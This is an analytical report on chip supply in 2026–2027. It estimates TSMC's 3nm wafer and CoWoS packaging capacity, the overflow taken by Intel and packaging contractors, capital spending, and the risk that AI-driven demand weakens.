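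Haas Liu of Bank of America raised the risk that packaging could help Intel win wafer orders. Wei replied that packaging and wafer manufacturing were different businesses. If one led to the other, he said, people would expect ASE to compete in wafers as well.

The comparison with ASE is weak because Intel, unlike ASE, has advanced wafer factories to offer its packaging customers. Chen (2026), in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*, cited supply-chain sources who said Intel wanted to offer everything from advanced processes to assembly and testing. In June, when Intel appointed Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of SK hynix, to lead packaging, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also spoke of tightly coupling advanced logic with memory and networking.

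Packaging work could gradually win Intel wafer orders. A customer would learn how well Intel keeps to a schedule and handles problems, and might then order a small supporting die for a package whose main processor still comes from TSMC. A larger order could follow. But EMIB also makes it easier to stay with TSMC for wafers, because it accepts dies from other foundries and so removes one reason to look elsewhere.

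So far the contrary view is plausible but unproven. Microsoft's agreement includes Intel processors as well as packaging, but those processors are Intel's own products, so their inclusion does not show that Microsoft will have Intel manufacture chips that Microsoft designed. Intel told investors in April that it expected early customer commitments to its newest processes between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. If those commitments came from companies that were already packaging customers, Wei's distinction between the two businesses would look less secure.

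### How much the overflow can absorb

Morgan Stanley put total demand for 2026 at 1.384 million CoWoS-type wafers. If TSMC could process about 1.25 million, other companies needed to supply about 134,000. As a rough estimate, ASE alone might have covered that, since it could process about 177,000 if its capacity rose steadily from 7,000 wafers a month to 22,500 over the year. Amkor had additional capacity.

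That seems to leave no shortage, which does not fit Wei's description in July. Morgan Stanley's estimates may already allow for other limits, such as the supply of 3nm wafers and HBM, and so understate what customers would have bought without them. Much of the new capacity also arrived late in the year, and a contractor line with spare space cannot take Rubins if it is approved only for simpler products. SemiWiki described customers waiting several months to about a year for a place on TSMC's lines.

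The gap is larger in 2027, when Morgan Stanley expected demand of 2.682 million wafers. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily over the year from 130,000 wafers a month to the 200,000 that DIGITIMES reported as a minimum, it could process about 1.98 million. Other suppliers would have to process the remaining 700,000 or so, an average of 58,000 a month.

| Possible source in 2027 | Wafers over the year |
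|---|---|
| TSMC | 1,980,000 |
| ASE and SPIL, at 20,000–25,000 a month | 240,000–300,000 |
| Amkor, if it matches them | 240,000–300,000 |
| Still missing | 102,000–222,000 |

The contractors could therefore cover about two-thirds to 85% of the gap without growing in 2027, and they plan to grow. The figure for Amkor is an assumption based on DIGITIMES's ranking. TSMC could also add more capacity than the minimum, or customers could run short of other parts and need less packaging.

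EMIB does not fit neatly into this table because it needs no full interposer. Filling the remaining gap would require about 500,000 to 1.1 million very large packages, at five to a wafer. That would be a very steep increase for Intel, which had only just made its first batches in December 2026. Intel is more likely to make a noticeable difference in 2028, or late in 2027 if its first customer increases production quickly.

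On these estimates, TrendForce was right to count outside packaging as a source of relief by 2027, with most of the early relief coming from the contractors. But packaging companies all depend on equipment suppliers that, Brown reported, could fill only about half of incoming orders. If ASE gets a bonding machine that TSMC would otherwise have bought, the customer gains a second supplier without any increase in the industry's total capacity.

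## How TSMC is adding capacity, and whether the shortage is easing

Easing the shortage of 3nm wafers depends on TSMC's own expansion, since outside packaging companies cannot relieve it. TSMC has announced four new 3nm factories, but none will start volume production before 2027. Packaging capacity is growing faster, which is one reason TrendForce forecast in April that the packaging shortage would begin to ease slightly by 2027. In early December 2026, there was still little sign that the packaging shortage was easing.

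### Four new 3nm factories

Wei announced three of the factories on TSMC's April call, when he dropped the company's practice of not expanding a process once it had reached its capacity target. He added a fourth in October, according to 张. The table's last column adds the one to two years Wei says a factory needs to reach full output.

| Factory | Volume production, April plan | Volume production, October plan | Full output |
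|---|---|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 | First half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Another factory in Tainan | – | First half of 2028 | First half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |

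The Arizona schedule has changed little, since the new third-quarter date falls within the original second-half target and Wei described it as only slightly earlier than planned. The additional Tainan factory matters more, but it won't help customers who need wafers in 2027.

This factory is due to start production 15 to 20 months after Wei announced it, though he says a factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC is probably using a building that it had already started or planned for another process. It made a similar change in Japan, where it decided only in 2026 to use 3nm in its second factory.

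The expansion also makes more financial sense than it would have a few years ago. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in April that he expected the gross margin on 3nm to reach the company average in the second half of 2026. He also said that margins on a process are generally very high once TSMC has written off the cost of its equipment. The new factories will have new equipment, so they will take years to reach those margins.

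### Why a factory takes years

A chip factory needs foundations that keep vibration away from the lithography machines, which must line up each layer with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Builders also install fans and filters to keep the air clean, and pipes for very pure water and dozens of gases and chemicals. Technicians then bring in hundreds of machines, connect each one to these supplies and test it.

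In Arizona, the second stage, from finished building to volume production, should take well over a year. TSMC had finished the building by mid-April 2026, was still moving in and installing machines in October, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

Even then, only some of the machines are in place. Engineers process trial wafers and compare them with wafers from an older factory to find small differences that reduce the yield. Each wafer takes months to process, so the engineers may wait that long to learn whether a correction worked. Customers also want to test chips from the new site before they rely on it.

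The factories TSMC opens in 2027 will add much less to that year's supply than the announcements might suggest. For example, a factory might open in July 2027 and add capacity steadily until it reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. If each wafer takes three months to process, the factory would finish only about 7,500 wafers by the end of 2027, compared with 360,000 a year at full capacity.

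More money can shorten this process only a little, partly because the machines are scarce too. On TSMC's July call, Huang said the company did not foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October he was calling equipment supply tight, although he said TSMC had prepared by working with suppliers well in advance. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, had announced in July that it would expand its capacity for 2028.

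### What TSMC can add sooner

Until the new factories open, TSMC has to get more 3nm wafers from its existing factories. It is converting 5nm equipment in Tainan, raising the productivity of its lines, and sharing work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm factories.

TSMC can convert 5nm lines to 3nm because the two processes use many of the same machines. It keeps those, replaces or adjusts others, and adds equipment for steps that 5nm doesn't need. This is much quicker than constructing a new building, but TSMC loses the 5nm wafers the line used to make, which customers still want for Blackwell GPUs and other 4nm chips.

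TSMC's revenue forecasts suggest that these measures helped. In April the company expected its 2026 revenue in dollars to grow by more than 30%. It raised this to slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October. TSMC could already sell nearly everything it made on its newest lines, so higher demand alone couldn't have made it grow faster. Much of the improvement probably came from extra wafers, and some from higher prices and more expensive products.

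The expansion of 2nm should also ease the 3nm shortage. TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2nm family to more than double in 2027, which will let phone companies move more of their best chips off the 3nm lines. If half of the phone chips that SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to make on 3nm in 2026 moved to 2nm, that would free 3nm capacity for about 218,000 wafers a year, far more than a new factory could finish in its first few months.

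SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI's share of 3nm output in 2027 already assumes that many phone chips will have left 3nm, so their departure adds no relief beyond existing forecasts. The 2nm lines also need cleanroom space and lithography machines that TSMC might otherwise use for 3nm.

### Whether 3nm has overtaken 5nm

TrendForce forecast that global 3nm capacity would exceed 5/4nm capacity by the end of 2026. TSMC doesn't publish either figure, but its revenue provides a rough check on the forecast.

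In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned about 18% more revenue from 3nm than from 5nm (including 4nm). If a 3nm wafer sells for 18% more than a 5nm wafer, TSMC sold equal numbers of each. If it sells for 25% more, TSMC sold about 6% fewer 3nm wafers.

TSMC's revenue trend supports TrendForce's claim. Revenue from 3nm was 69% of revenue from 5nm in the first quarter, 91% in the second and 118% in the third. If the ratio rose by another 27 percentage points in the fourth quarter, it would reach about 145%, and TSMC would be selling more 3nm wafers than 5nm wafers unless 3nm wafers cost at least 45% more. Converting 5nm capacity to 3nm speeds up the change because it raises 3nm capacity while reducing 5nm capacity. If TSMC started with capacity for 150,000 wafers a month at each node and converted 10,000 from 5nm to 3nm, 3nm capacity would exceed 5nm capacity by up to 20,000 wafers a month.

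Sales are an imperfect guide to capacity, though. SemiAnalysis expected the 3nm lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of the year, so sales would overstate 3nm capacity. TrendForce's forecast also covers the whole world, including Samsung's 5nm and 4nm lines.

Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs recalled on the July call that a chart from TSMC's spring technology symposium showed the combined capacity of 3nm and 5nm growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would roughly triple it. For 3nm to make up more than half of the 2027 total, 5nm capacity would have to grow by less than about 50% over the same period. That seems achievable because TSMC is converting 5nm equipment, but the company has not said how much 5nm capacity it built before the conversions began. Wei told Yu that the growth figures were now higher but did not give new ones.

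TrendForce's forecast for TSMC is probably right for the end of 2026 or soon afterwards, but its worldwide forecast is harder to confirm. The prediction that 3nm will rank second only to 28nm by 2027 is easier to believe if 3nm has already passed 5nm, because the Tainan and Arizona factories will both have opened by the end of 2027.

### The 60% increase in CoWoS capacity

TrendForce did not say what capacity TSMC's planned CoWoS expansion of more than 60% starts from, but a good guess is 125,000 wafers a month, the target in Zeng's estimate for IDC. A 60% increase would bring that to 200,000, and DIGITIMES reported in July that TSMC would reach at least that number in 2027.

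Other estimates for the end of 2026 are 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month (Commercial Times, December 2025) and 130,000 (Morgan Stanley, September 2026). The table below assumes that capacity was 77,500 wafers a month in December 2025, the midpoint of Commercial Times' estimate for that month, and that it rises steadily to 200,000 at the end of 2027.

| Wafers per month, end of 2026 | Growth in the monthly rate during 2027 | Growth in annual output, 2026 to 2027 |
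|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 67% | 62% |
| 125,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 130,000 | 54% | 59% |

Whether capacity is measured as a year-end rate or a year's output matters little here. TrendForce probably meant annual capacity in 2027 compared with 2026, because it counts packaging capacity by year in its client report and cites the expansion in its release as a reason to expect relief by 2027. An increase of slightly more than 60% is plausible on that measure.

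But the figure also fits the growth in 2026, when capacity rose 56% to 67%, from 75,000 or 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 125,000 at the end of 2026. If TrendForce meant that expansion, most of the new capacity was in place by December 2026 and customers were still waiting.

The table's assumption of steady growth may also be too optimistic. Packaging machines that TSMC ordered in July 2026 would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install and test them. If capacity stayed at 125,000 wafers a month until the end of June 2027 and then climbed steadily to 200,000 by December, monthly capacity would still end the year 60% higher, but output over the year would grow by only 42%.

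Packages are also getting larger, so their number will grow more slowly than wafer capacity. If all the capacity moved from Blackwell to Rubin, a 60% increase in wafers would produce only about 32% more packages.

### What the capital budget buys

TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. It said in April that it would spend close to the top of that range, raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July, and left it unchanged in October. The company spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. To reach the bottom of the current range, it has to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than it spent in the second.

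A large equipment payment late in the year could explain this, and Huang already knew the third-quarter figure when he confirmed the budget. But a company waiting for scarce machines can also end the year with money unspent. The fourth-quarter figure, due in January, will be one of the better signs of whether a shortage of equipment is slowing the expansion.

Part of the increase pays for higher prices. When Felix Pan of KGI asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei said the main reason was rising demand and the second was higher equipment costs. If machines and construction cost 5% more, $62 billion buys only what $59 billion bought before.

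About 70% to 80% of the budget goes to advanced processes. Another 10% to 20% goes to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Even the low end of that range is about twice what TSMC spent on these items in 2024. Yu asked why TSMC did not report packaging separately, and Wei replied that the company moved money to whichever machines were holding up production.

Packaging lines need less capital than wafer lines, as Yu pointed out, so the small share does not mean that TSMC is neglecting packaging. Packaging lines can also go into older buildings. TSMC is closing two factories that process smaller 6- and 8-inch wafers and plans to use the space to support its most advanced products. Wei did not say what would go there, but packaging or testing would be easier to fit than a 3nm line.

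TSMC's spending will rise again in 2027. The company said in October that it was too early to give a figure, but according to 张, the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC spent $101 billion in total over the three years to 2025. Buying machines for finished buildings could add capacity within a year or so, while spending on new buildings will add little before 2029.

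Much of the later spending will not add 3nm capacity. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for at least four more factories. Those that make wafers will use 2nm or newer processes, and the others will do advanced packaging. TSMC is also considering Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project by Tesla and SpaceX, on condition that TSMC runs the plant.

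### Whether the shortage is easing

TrendForce forecast slight relief only for 2.5D packaging. Most of TSMC's statements during 2026 covered its advanced capacity in general, so they can't directly contradict the forecast, but they make it look optimistic.

In April, Hariharan asked Wei whether supply would still fall short of demand in 2027. Wei expected supply to remain "very tight" and gave this as the reason for building three more 3nm factories. He also called packaging "very tight", but did not say how long that would last.

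By summer, Wei was more emphatic. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, reported that after the June shareholder meeting Wei called the year's growth in demand "insane" and said TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck. In July he said packaging was limiting his customers' growth. When Hariharan asked whether TSMC would still be short of supply at the end of 2027, Wei declined to guarantee it. He expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but was not sure whether it would dip before then.

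Press accounts of the October call differ on whether TSMC expected the shortage to worsen. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customers' demand kept rising. In 郑's account, Wei said the gap was still large but he could not judge whether it would widen or narrow.

The company's prepared remarks contain neither statement, so both seem to come from answers to analysts. They may be answers to different questions, or one reporter may have turned a general remark about tight supply into a forecast. Neither reporter wrote that TSMC expects the shortage to ease, but 郑's version is safer to rely on because it resembles Wei's answer in July, when he also would not predict the balance between supply and demand.

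Evidence from November also suggests that the packaging shortage was not easing. TSMC's CoWoS lines were still full that month, according to DIGITIMES, and orders for server processors were going to contractors. TSMC would have less reason to outsource this work if the shortage were easing.

Capacity forecasts are easier to reconcile with TrendForce's view. On the estimates used earlier, TSMC and the contractors would fall 102,000 to 222,000 wafers short in 2027, only 4% to 8% of demand. A slightly lower demand forecast could close that gap.

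However, the same method finds no gap in 2026, when customers clearly faced one. It is too rough to show whether a small shortage will get slightly better or worse, so it can't test TrendForce's forecast that the shortage will "ease slightly." TrendForce was probably wrong if it meant that relief would be visible by the start of 2027. If it meant some time during 2027, relief is most likely in the second half, once TSMC has installed the equipment it ordered in 2026.

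The 3nm shortage shows no comparable sign of easing. The only new factory due in the first half of 2027 will still be far from full output at the end of that year. TSMC's decision in October to add another for 2028 suggests that it expects to need more than the first three to meet demand.

### The risk of weaker demand

The shortage could also end because customers buy less, which investors began to take more seriously as a possibility in the autumn. Shares in Samsung, SK hynix and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron fell sharply on 15 October, the day of TSMC's call. 박 attributed the wider sell-off to calls for slower AI development, doubts about profits and financing, and fear of higher interest rates.

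Share prices continued to fall, and on 5 November technology shares had their worst day in a year. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the PHLX index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

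Share prices can fall without anyone cancelling an order, because higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay for the same expected profits. But many AI companies and data-centre builders need to borrow or sell shares to pay for chips, and some will have to build less if interest rates rise and share prices fall. The largest cloud companies can fund more of their spending from profits, so they have more time to adjust.

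A lack of electricity could delay demand even if the money is available. A data centre without a grid connection cannot use its accelerators, and an owner who expects to wait six months for power has little reason to take delivery now. If such delays pushed 10% of the CoWoS demand that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2027 into 2028, TSMC and the contractors would need about 268,000 fewer wafers in 2027, which is more than the whole gap above. The shortage would seem to have ended, although customers would still want the chips later.

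TSMC says it has already taken these limits into account. By October it had expanded its checks on data centres, sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said the results were good. According to 박, TSMC also considers cloud companies' finances and investment plans, and still finds more demand than it can supply. TSMC reported no sign of a slowdown.

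These checks are more useful than customers' forecasts alone, and TSMC backed its view by keeping its budget and adding a factory. But chip shares were falling that day, so it also had an obvious reason to reassure investors. And an inspection in 2026 cannot show whether a site's owner will be able to afford another site in 2028.

Morgan Stanley's US analysts expected growth in the largest cloud companies' data-centre spending to slow sharply in 2028. By then TSMC will have opened at least three of its four new 3nm factories, and most of them will still be increasing output. A slowdown would therefore come just as supply was growing fastest, and TSMC would still bear the cost of any idle equipment.

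TSMC has misjudged a boom before. In 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years, and by 2023 its revenue was falling. In April and July 2026, analysts asked for another three-year spending figure, but Huang said only that the total would be much higher than in the previous three years.

TSMC has some protection this time. Phones, cars and HBM base dies also use 3nm, so TSMC could fill an idle line with other orders, though perhaps at lower prices. Wei also said the timing of the extra Arizona investment would depend on the market. TSMC could delay those buildings fairly cheaply, but it has already committed most of the money for the factories opening in 2027.

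By early December, few suppliers seemed to be preparing for a slowdown. Nvidia's supply commitments were still growing in the quarter to October, although that quarter ended before the worst of the fall in shares. Ibiden's decision to spend more on GPU substrates is stronger evidence, because it came on 30 November, after two months of falling prices, and the new capacity will not open before 2030.
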